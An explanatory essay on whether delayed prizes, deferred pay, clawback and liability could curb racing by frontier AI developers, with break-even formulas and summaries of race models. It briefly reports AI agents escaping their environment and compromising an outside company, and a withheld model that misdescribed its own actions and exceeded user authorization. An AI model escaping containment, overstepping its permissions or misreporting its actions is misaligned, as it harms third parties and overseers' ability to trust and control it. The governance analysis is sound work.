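# Delayed rewards and penalties as a check on racing by AI developers

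## What are delayed rewards meant to change in the AI race?

A delayed reward or penalty comes years after the conduct it concerns. A company that launches a successful AI model sees sales and publicity within weeks. If the model later causes an accident, the lawsuits may take a decade to reach a verdict, and a prize for safety work may take just as long to arrive. Economists and lawyers have studied delayed rewards and penalties in banking, executive pay and industries whose products harm people slowly. People who work on AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions that steer the technology, are interested in them because they might discourage racing, which means giving up safety or caution to reach a capability or a market before rivals. If developers benefit from speed immediately but from care only years later or never, a large enough delayed reward for care might change their decision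 to race.

The companies in question are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. In late 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and they compete with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. All of these American developers except OpenAI are now publicly traded or belong to a company that is. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have traded for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and Anthropic followed on November 19 (Associated Press, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing on safety grounds (Revell, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, September 2026). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes,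 *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

### Releasing now or testing for longer

Suppose a developer has finished training a model that is better than anything its rivals sell, and its safety team asks for three more months of tests. According to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), if the company refused and released the model now, users' prompts and corrections would start to improve it, and customers would build their work around it and find it hard to switch. The company's lead could also grow if the model helps its programmers build the next one. These gains begin on the day of release, and most go to the company, its staff and its investors.

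The harm from a dangerous model comes later, and much of it falls on people other than the developer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions, escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no say in how carefully OpenAI contained the agents. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gives the episode as one reason OpenAI paused parts of its model development.

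Early release also benefits outsiders, so the public loses something too when a company waits three months. Choi and colleagues find that a developer without competitors chooses the best release date for society only when the harm to others, divided by the harm the company pays for, equals the benefit to users divided by the company's profit. Suppose a disaster costs $10 billion and the company pays $2 billion of that. Others bear four times what the company bears, so its timing is right only if users also gain four times its profit. If users gain less, the company releases too readily. Competition adds a separate reason to hurry.

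OpenAI faced a similar choice in September 2026, when it held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar," Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Results had worsened on two safety tests, according to 吕 (2026) in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The model did not always describe its own actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorized. On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5. That release included extra protections against misuse for hacking, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic was cutting corners, but it does show that rivals keep selling while a company waits.

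Some delayed rewards for care already exist. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point to reputation, lawsuits and regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years has good reason to sell safe products. They think these incentives are weaker in AI than in most industries, because customers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is and because accidents also hurt people who never bought it. They also concede that being first may bring little benefit. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Where that advantage is large, a company loses little by spending three months on testing, and there is not much racing to correct.

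### Three families of delayed payoff

There are three kinds of proposals to strengthen delayed rewards and penalties. The first is the retroactive prize, which a donor or government pays for conduct or work that has turned out well. For example, a foundation could promise in 2026 to pay $1 billion in 2036 to developers whose safety testing an independent panel then judges to have prevented serious harm.

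Vesting and recoverable pay form the second family. Vesting is the schedule by which an employee comes to own equity (shares or rights to shares). Someone whose grant vests evenly over four years keeps half of it if they quit after two. Many grants begin with a vesting cliff, an initial period, often a year, during which nothing vests. A lock-up stops insiders from selling shares they already own until some months after a listing, though companies can make exceptions. Anthropic's staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

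Deferral means paying a bonus later than the employee earned it. Lawyers call it malus when the employer cancels a deferred bonus before paying it. Clawback means taking back pay the employee has already received. With malus the employer still holds the money, whereas with clawback it has to recover the money from someone who may have spent it or may fight the demand in court. A developer could, for instance, hold back half of its chief executive's 2026 bonus until 2031 and cancel it if investigators find that the company skipped tests it had promised to run.

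The third family is the liability tail, which consists of legal claims that can arise long after the act that caused the harm. A hospital might sue in 2034 over a flaw that a developer overlooked in a model released in 2026. The threat is limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court would award, and such a company has little reason to worry about the damages it could not pay.

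Delay weakens all of these instruments. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a later payoff loses value to the person deciding. At 3 percent a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $74 today. At 10 percent, it is worth about $39. Many people also give extra weight to whatever happens now, which economists call present bias.

### Late pay can still reward winning

People with money at stake in the distant future will not necessarily act carefully, and most of the argument about delayed payoffs depends on understanding why.

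Suppose an engineer has shares that vest in four years and will then be worth $3 million if the company leads the industry or $1 million if a rival has overtaken it. If skipping the three months of tests raises the company's chance of leading from 40 to 60 percent, the expected value of the shares rises from $1.8 million to $2.2 million. The extra $400,000 rewards skipping the tests, even though the engineer must wait four years for it. At a discount rate of 10 percent, it is worth about $273,000 today. Extending the vesting period to eight years would cut that to about $187,000 but would not make it a reward for care.

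The general rule is short. A late payment affects today's decision by

(discount factor) × (expected payment after careful conduct − expected payment after racing),

where the discount factor is the share of its value that a payment keeps over the wait. The factor is always positive. A longer wait makes the whole product smaller, but only the terms of the payment can change its sign.

The shares could also carry a condition that the engineer loses them if a later inquiry finds that the company skipped the tests. If the inquiry has a 30 percent chance of finding out, the expected value after racing falls to $1.54 million, less than the $1.8 million from careful testing. If the chance is only 10 percent, racing is still worth more, at $1.98 million. So the condition has to depend on whether the company was careful, and someone has to be able to check that years later.

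Ordinary equity gives developers some reason to be careful, since a disaster that ruins the company also ruins its shares. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this with competing developers, where a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the stakes of all. Each developer in the model still races, because it keeps its own gains from speed but counts only its share of the danger that its speed adds. Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth, however many other people the disaster hurts.

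Prizes, like equity, can encourage racing even when they are paid years later. An award in 2036 for the most useful AI system of the decade, for example, would pay developers to race. Liability depends on a better condition, because a company pays only if harm occurs, and careful testing makes harm less likely.

### Whose choices matter

"The company" does not decide to release a model. Particular people do, and each instrument reaches some of them and misses others.

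Founders and chief executives have the most direct control over timing. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first main phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He was also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects including alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The delay could grow if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). A deferred bonus has little influence on people in this position, because founders often own shares worth far more than any bonus. At Meta and Alphabet, founders also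 hold shares with extra votes, which let them overrule other shareholders.

Boards of directors hire and dismiss the chief executive and approve executive pay, so they would have to write malus and clawback into a contract. They may hesitate to impose terms that a rival employer does not.

Researchers rarely have the final word on a release, but companies need them, and they can leave. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Earlier that month Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives," according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. By late July 2026, a public statement named Pacing the Frontier had 1,134 signatures from employees of frontier developers, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy posted online (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*,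 2026). The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Vesting and recoverable pay affect these employees directly. So does their outside option, meaning what they could earn at another employer, which limits how much of their pay a developer can hold back.

Investors decide how much money a developer has to spend. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI cut the target for its current fundraising round from $30 billion to $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Bonus rules do not affect investors. Liability affects them only through the value of their shares, and they can sell those shares before anyone brings a claim.

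The company, not its leaders, pays damages and receives prizes. These change behavior only if the people in charge expect to still be there when the money is paid, or if the share price reflects it sooner. Existing agreements add little pressure on companies. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it sets no penalties and does not address how fast they develop AI.

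### Three meanings of short-termism

Critics often accuse the AI industry of short-term thinking. The phrase covers at least three different problems, and a delayed reward or penalty that solves one of them may do nothing about the others.

An impatient executive may believe that a prize will arrive in ten years but care much less about money that far off. A bigger prize or an earlier date would help.

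Developers may also doubt that the reward or penalty will ever come. The foundation might run out of money, a court might find no proof of who caused the harm, or the company might go bankrupt before it has to pay. Even a very patient person would then give the reward or penalty little weight. Putting the prize money in a trust today, or requiring developers to insure themselves against claims, addresses this doubt more directly than making the prize larger.

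The last is fear of being overtaken, which can make a developer race even if it is neither impatient nor doubtful. Choi and colleagues describe cases in which two companies would each wait if they expected the other to wait, but both rush because they expect the other to rush. They call this a race driven by "fear of missing out." In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies with enough competitors race toward AI that matches people at most mental work, even when they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. Dziuda's explanation, in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

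This fear may matter more than impatience. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier AI, argues that for many developers the most pressing threat to survival is probably falling behind competitors, since huge liability claims are rare and uncertain. In Gan's model, impatience and the harm that developers do not pay for together account for less than a tenth of the pressure to race, and the contest with rivals accounts for the rest. But that split depends a good deal on Gan's inputs. Gan assumed a low discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, then set the strength of the contest to account for whatever pressure the other two factors left unexplained.

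Executives' statements also suggest that developers fear falling behind if they slow down alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant somewhat less growth. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), any of them could in theory have slowed down at any time, yet their proposals rely on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government. Calls for joint action are easy to make, and they would also suit a company that merely wanted its rivals to slow down. But if the fear is real, a reward for one developer's care has to make up for losing its lead, unless its rivals face the same terms.

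## How large must a delayed payoff be to outweigh a gain today?

Take one developer and hold its rivals' plans fixed. If waiting three months would cost the company $1 billion, a later reward has to be worth at least $1 billion to it today. Splitting the expected payment into its parts gives a break-even condition:

(change in the chance of earning the payoff) × (chance of payment once earned) × payoff / (1 + r)^T ≥ gain from racing today

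where r is the discount rate and T is the number of years until payment.

The gain from racing is everything the developer would lose by waiting, including the long-run value of its lead. The change in the chance of earning the payoff is the chance if the developer is careful minus the chance if it races. If a company would have a 70 percent chance of winning a prize after full testing and a 30 percent chance after a rushed release, the change is 0.4. For a company that would win either way, the change is zero, so no prize of any size would alter its decision. The chance of payment accounts for the risk that the payer cannot or will not keep its promise. Dividing by (1 + r)^T converts the later sum into today's value.

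The condition also applies to penalties. The payoff is then the damages, and the change is how much racing raises the chance of owing them.

Suppose racing is worth $1 billion to a developer, taking care raises its chance of earning a prize by 40 percentage points, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that an earned prize will be paid. Each promised dollar is then worth 20 cents before discounting for delay, so even a perfectly patient developer would need a $5 billion prize. This table gives the prize, in billions of dollars, that less patient developers would need.

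| Discount rate | 10 years, 50% chance of payment | 10 years, certain payment | 3 years, 50% chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.1 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| 15% | 20.2 | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| 30% | 68.9 | 34.5 | 11.0 |

Measured discount rates vary widely between people and between companies, so the same delayed reward could easily persuade one developer but not another.

### Which term is cheapest to improve

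Promising more money is an expensive way to meet the condition. With a ten-year wait at 15 percent, each extra dollar adds only about five cents to the prize's present value.

Making payment more certain is often much cheaper than offering a larger prize. If a foundation fully intends to pay but developers think there is only a 50 percent chance that it will, it has to offer twice as much. Putting the money in a trust that the foundation cannot touch would cut the prize from $20.2 billion to $10.1 billion. This saves money only if the developers were too pessimistic, because a foundation that would have paid only half the time spends the same on average either way.

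Shortening the wait helps most when developers are impatient. At a discount rate of 15 percent a year, paying five years sooner halves the required prize, while at 5 percent, even replacing a ten-year wait with immediate payment would cut it by less than 40 percent. The cost also depends on the return the payer earns on its money. A foundation that earns 4 percent a year would have to set aside $13.7 billion now to pay $20.2 billion in ten years, but only $6.8 billion to pay $7.6 billion in three.

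Three years may be too short to learn whether the testing was good, and a panel that decides early will make more mistakes. But the prize could still work even if the panel made many. At a 15 percent annual discount rate, a $20.2 billion prize paid after three years would outweigh the gain today even if care raised the chance of winning it by only 15 percentage points.

Better evidence, such as test records that an outside auditor keeps, would increase the difference that care makes to the chance of winning. Doubling that difference from 0.4 to 0.8 halves the prize needed. The payer should also consider the chances themselves. Raising the chance of winning from 10 to 50 percent gives the same incentive as raising it from 50 to 90 percent, but in the second case the payer awards the prize to careful developers almost twice as often.

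Finally, someone could reduce the gain from racing. For instance, if rivals also waited, the developer would lose less of its lead by testing. Each dollar cut from the gain lowers the prize that must be promised by about $20, at 15 percent over ten years.

### When nobody can collect

If an AI catastrophe killed everyone or destroyed the courts, no one could collect a penalty, so increasing it would make no difference. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) applies the same reasoning to investments, since people presumably don't value a payout that would arrive after human extinction.

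Suppose racing adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that costs outsiders $50 billion, and another percentage point to the chance of human extinction. A perfect court would make the developer pay for the accident, adding $500 million to its expected costs, but could never make it pay for extinction. A developer that gains $1 billion by racing would still race. Courts could try to make up the shortfall by awarding extra damages for near misses.

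A prize doesn't have this problem, because the payer owes it only if people are still around. But a prize for survival alone gives a developer little reason to change. A government might promise every developer a prize in 2036 if no catastrophe has happened by then. If one company's care raised the chance of survival by one percentage point, the prize would have to be about $809 billion per developer, at a 15 percent discount rate and an even chance of payment. A company that expected its rivals to decide the outcome would need even more. The $20.2 billion prize is so much smaller because it depends on the company's own conduct, which changes its chance of winning by 40 percentage points.

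Expecting a catastrophe can also make any late payment less attractive. If a developer sees a 20 percent chance that everyone will die before the prize is due, the required prize rises from $20.2 billion to $25.3 billion. This assumes the developer enjoys the gain from racing before the catastrophe. But founders tend to hold such gains as company shares, which would become worthless too. The risk then reduces the value of the gain and the prize by the same proportion, so the required prize stays at $20.2 billion.

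### Will money matter after AGI?

Some people in the industry wonder whether money will matter much after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people. OpenAI once warned investors that it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world" (NDTV, *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?*) and told them to think of an investment as a donation (heise online, *Investments are donations*). An executive who took this literally would give almost no weight to a bonus due after AGI.

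Investors do not seem to have taken the warning literally. OpenAI was worth $852 billion when it filed confidentially for a share listing in 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Such warnings also help protect a company from disappointed investors, so this one is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believe.

OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company's current page on its ownership, no longer carries the warning. It describes ordinary shares and a long-delayed payoff. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, will receive significant additional equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17 percent a year. The people who agreed to this evidently thought wealth in 2040 might still be useful. But the extra equity depends on the share price, so it gives the Foundation a reason to want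 growth and no separate reward for care.

Money might even matter more after AGI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models an economy where AI no longer needs human mental work. In that model, if governments do nothing, capital owners' share of income approaches 100 percent and workers' share approaches zero. An engineer who expects this has good reason to value stock that vests late, because it may have to replace a salary.

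*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote except for the preface, reaches a similar result for investors. In its main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total output by half but cuts the typical household's spending by a quarter. AI shares pay out more just when the household needs the money, so people bid up their price. A higher risk of extinction weakens this reason to buy them. An engineer who fears being replaced might therefore prefer deferred AI shares to an equal amount of deferred cash, although ordinary shares would also reward the engineer if the company won the race.

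The date of payment may be crucial. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that each household's share of AI labor depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. If that happens in 2031, a prize due in 2036 comes too late to buy a larger share, unless the developer can borrow against it. Profits from racing arrive in time. So a developer who thinks money will matter enormously could still find a late prize unattractive.

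### AI timelines and interest rates

Interest rates offer a rough way to see how investors value money in a future with advanced AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is impatience, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. People who expect to be much richer later want to spend more now, so they save less and borrow more, which pushes interest rates up. Fear of extinction has the same effect, since people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see.

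With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 1 percent a year implies an interest rate of 2 percent. If AI raised growth to 30 percent, the rate would be 31 percent. In the earlier example, a developer would require a prize of $6.1 billion at the 2 percent rate and $74.4 billion at the 31 percent rate. If it expected the faster growth to begin after five years, it would require about $21.3 billion.

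In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Developers who expect such AI soon would have to believe that markets were wrong, and they might discount a delayed payoff much more heavily than bond investors do.

The link between growth and interest rates has several weak points. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues themselves describe cases in which fast growth would not raise rates. If growth brought new goods that people badly wanted, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich they became. Uncertainty can also hold rates down, because people who fear losing out save more.

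So far, bond yields have moved the opposite way from what the simple theory predicts. Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Long-term US government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines came mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

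In a simple model, that could mean investors came to expect slower growth in consumption, or a smaller chance of either extinction or limitless plenty. But there are other explanations. For example, AI might enrich people who save heavily, and they would buy more bonds. Blockworks reported that Maresca, whose 2025 model predicts higher interest rates, found in a second paper that AI could lower them even while growth accelerates.

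*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studies the natural interest rate, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. US estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day periods around AI news, so AI news does not explain the rise.

Company spending suggests faster growth than bond prices do, but it doesn't suggest that interest rates will jump to 31 percent. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from AI investment that long-term growth will average about 7 percent a year, with substantial risk. In their model, the risk-free interest rate rises by only half a percentage point, because people also save against the risk, while the extra return that shareholders demand rises by about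 three points. If both increases raised a developer's discount rate from 15 to 18.5 percent, the required prize would grow from $20.2 billion to $27.3 billion.

These are the views of investors as a whole, and a founder who expects AGI in three years may be far less patient. One remedy would be to let the developer sell its claim to a prize after finishing the tests, so that a patient investor does the waiting. If the developer could sell before the tests, it would have the money and no further reason to run them.

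### Founders who are already rich

An extra million dollars means less to a billionaire than to an engineer, but the calculations so far treat every dollar as equally valuable. Chow and colleagues set σ to 1 in their example, which assumes that each doubling of spending adds the same satisfaction. If the same holds for wealth, a $1 billion prize matters as much to a founder with $20 billion as $100,000 does to an engineer with $2 million.

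This does not by itself make racing more attractive, because the founder also cares less about the money to be made by racing. But founders may want to be first for reasons other than money, such as fame or a belief that they would handle the technology better than their rivals. Suppose getting there first would please this founder as much as an extra $2 billion. With a ten-year wait, a 15 percent discount rate and the same chances as before, the founder's personal prize would have to be about $40 billion if every billion were equally satisfying. But because each additional billion adds less satisfaction than the one before, the prize would have to be about $118 billion.

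Penalties lose less of their effect than rewards do as they get larger. On the same assumption, losing half of one's fortune hurts about 1.7 times as much as gaining the same sum pleases. Taking back a founder's shares could therefore have more effect than offering a prize of equal value, if a court or board could do it.

Founders may also care about being richer than other founders. Chow and colleagues note that if people valued only their position relative to others, growth that enriched everyone equally would not make an extra dollar less valuable. A prize that only one founder could win would then keep its appeal.

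### What waiting costs people alive today

Some people favor speed because they think it will save lives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and such an AI might cure most of what kills them. A developer who agrees will see those deaths as a reason not to wait, and a cash prize may do little to outweigh it.

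In his simplest calculation, Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if all goes well. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the same formula would give a limit of 33 percent. Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now. Anyone who cares about future generations has more to lose from extinction and would accept less risk.

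Launching now or never is also a very different choice from launching now or after three months of testing. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, waiting is often worthwhile, though usually for less than ten years. People in his model have a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, so three months of tests would be worthwhile if they cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.6 percentage points. At the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.2 points would be enough. If rivals are close behind, one company's pause may delay the medical benefits by much less than three months.

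Discounting can favor caution. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, Bostrom finds that launching superintelligence later is generally better, because centuries of extra life count for less while the risk of dying soon counts almost in full. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, discounting can instead favor launching sooner.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. Bostrom expects researchers to learn more from studying the finished system during this pause than from working on its predecessors. Someone who accepts this argument could support a prize for testing a finished model and still oppose one for slowing the research leading to it.

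## What do models and experiments on AI races show?

Developers react to their rivals' plans, but the break-even condition treats those plans as fixed. If a prize persuades one developer to test for three more months, a competitor may rush to overtake it, or may also take more time because it feels less pressure. Economists analyze such reactions with game theory. They write down what each company gets from each outcome and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company would do better by changing only its own.

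### How a lead makes caution affordable

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race in which each developer has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster, which would leave everyone with nothing. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus the enmity to each loser, where enmity measures how bad losing to a rival is compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0.4, for example, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.6 to a loser.

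Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate this model and build on it. When the developers know one another's capabilities, the result is

winner's safety = lead / enmity,

up to a maximum of 1, where the lead is the gap in capability between the top two.

The formula comes from the runner-up's decision. Suppose the lead is 0.3, enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would make victory worth about 0.3. Staying behind is also worth 0.3 (half of 0.6), so overtaking gains it nothing. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would overtake. At an enmity of 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster, the same leader can choose a safety of at most 0.3 without being overtaken, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

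More competitors make the race more dangerous, because the top two tend to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and enmity is 0.5, the average risk of disaster is 23 percent with two developers and 45 percent with five. Knowing rivals' capabilities can also raise the risk. In this model, the race is safest when no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own.

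In the model, the race can be very dangerous even though all the payoffs come at the finish and no developer is impatient. If every developer discounted those payoffs at the same rate, the values of winning and losing would shrink in the same proportion, and the leader would choose the same level of safety.

A prize could change that choice, but the effect depends on who receives it. Suppose again that the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, and that a donor promises the winner a prize worth as much as victory itself if there is no disaster. The winner's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.4, because the runner-up now has more to gain by overtaking. If the donor instead promises that prize to every developer, safety rises to 1, because overtaking would not increase the runner-up's payment and would make a disaster that cancels it more likely.

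The shared prize is expensive, though. Each developer would have to receive as much as the race is worth, and about four times that if the prize were paid ten years after the race ended and developers discounted future money at 15 percent a year.

### Sharing the winnings

A windfall clause has a similar effect, using the winner's own money. It is a promise made in advance to give away a share of any extremely large AI profits. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly, and Bova and colleagues studied how it would affect a race.

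Let t be the share of the winnings that developers pledge and d be how bad they think the donation is compared with a disaster. If d is 0, they value a donated dollar as much as a dollar of their own. If d is 1, they might as well have a disaster. The losers get some satisfaction from the winner's donation too, so the clause narrows the gap between winning and losing. It multiplies enmity by

(1 − t) / (1 − t × d).

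With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.30 without a clause. If everyone pledges half and d is 0.2, enmity falls to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and safety rises to 0.54. A safe victory is then worth 0.9 to the leader instead of 1, but it is so much more likely that the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.49. Pledging about 74 percent would remove the risk of disaster and raise the leader's payoff to 0.85.

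Companies still have to sign the clause, and a developer that stayed out could benefit from a safer race while keeping all of its own profits. Bova and colleagues therefore have the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. Each company then compares a race in which all have signed with one in which none has.

If developers decide before anyone knows who is ahead, two developers with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2 would both pledge everything if d were no more than about 0.4. With five developers, the limit rises to about 0.67 because the race they want to escape is more dangerous. If they decide after learning who is ahead, all of them would accept some pledge when d is at most 1/(1 + the winner's safety without a clause). In the example with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the limit is 0.77. A leader so far ahead that it can already be fully safe without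 losing the race would be worse off if it signed.

The donation is due when the profits arrive, so impatient developers discount it no more than the prize they are racing for. But a pledge has less effect if rivals doubt that the winner will pay. If they see only a 50% chance of payment, a pledge of one half works like a pledge of one quarter, and safety in the example rises to only 0.38.

Bova and colleagues argue that the promise is credible because companies would rarely want to withdraw from the clause during the race. But a company that has won safely has already benefited from the clause and would save a fortune by refusing to pay. Bova and colleagues concede that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. So the clause depends heavily on AI companies keeping promises whose cost comes later, and on every serious competitor signing, including those in China.

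### Why a larger disaster may not slow the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows how the prospect of a larger disaster can fail to make developers more careful when two competitors are both able to deploy AGI.

Suppose deploying an AGI costs $10 billion, the AGI has a 60 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each competitor $100 billion. The first company to deploy gets the whole value of a safe AGI. It therefore expects to gain 60 percent of that value, minus $10 billion for deployment and $40 billion for the risk of disaster. A company that lets its rival go first also expects to lose $40 billion, because a disaster would hit both. Since the expected loss from a disaster is the same either way, each company prefers to deploy first if a safe AGI is worth more than about $17 billion.

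But deployment breaks even only if AGI is worth at least $83 billion, and the two companies make a combined profit only above $150 billion. Between $17 billion and $83 billion, each would rush to deploy even though it expects to lose money. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse disaster raises the upper threshold but not the lower one, so the region grows.

A company that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's is even more willing to deploy. If it gives itself a 60 percent chance of deploying safely and its rival a 50 percent chance, going first reduces its expected loss from disaster by $10 billion. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the company would go ahead even if AGI had no commercial value.

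More patient developers would behave no better in Tan's model, because the shared loss cancels at any discount rate. A penalty that only the deploying company pays would not cancel. To make companies wait until AGI is worth $150 billion, the penalty for an unsafe deployment would have to be $200 billion, twice what the disaster costs each of them. If the company discounted at 15 percent and a court took ten years to collect, the penalty would have to be about $800 billion. Alternatively, the companies could agree that the loser gets about 44 percent of AGI's value.

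Tan recognizes that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller penalties would still help. An independent custodian would have to hold the money before deployment. The company would forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not harm followed, so enforcement would not depend on courts surviving a disaster. Such a deposit could also be smaller than Tan's formula suggests. The AI has a 40 percent chance of being unsafe, and the $200 billion penalty applies only if it is, so a certain forfeit would need to be only $80 billion.

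The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one company holds back, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous AI. If waiting also gave the rival time to do more tests, a larger possible disaster would be a reason to wait. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modeled the choice companies face before a race begins, and found that both can hold back if the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

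*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When neither company is ahead of the other, both pause if their AI is only slightly ahead of safety research, and both race if it is far ahead. The size of the gap between AI and safety research at which they switch from pausing to racing depends on the discount rate, at least when danger rises in proportion to that gap. So patience can matter earlier in a race, even if it no longer helps at the moment Tan describes.

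Gan's model allows a rough comparison between penalties and prize sharing. In the model, three developers race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. That chance would fall to 33 percent if each developer had to take into account all the danger its own research adds. It would fall to 12 percent if arriving early no longer improved the odds of winning, and to 49 percent if that advantage were only halved. Gan took the 75 percent from a published scenario, so the ranking is more informative than the numbers, but the ranking also depends on how strong Gan assumed the contest to be.

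### When one developer holds back

Delayed payoffs could also help a developer commit to caution. A company that stood to lose a large deposit if it skipped tests could more easily convince rivals that it meant to go slowly.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, one company's commitment to safety can spread to others. Their policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), explains that if one company convincingly commits to more safety work and slower progress, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Rivals have less to fear from a slower competitor, so they can put more resources into safety themselves.

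Gan finds a weaker response. With three developers, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each company would keep anyway. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. One developer's restraint therefore achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. In Gan's main example, such a rule would lengthen the 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. A voluntary pledge to follow the same rule would not last, because each company would gain by breaking it. A delayed reward for care would therefore do far more good if every serious competitor could earn it.

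Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few competitors, it can also make AGI safer, because companies spend some of the resources on safety. In a crowded race, where companies compete even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, more resources make AGI more dangerous. A prize paid during such a race could therefore help fund it. Paying the prize after the race avoids this, unless developers can borrow against it.

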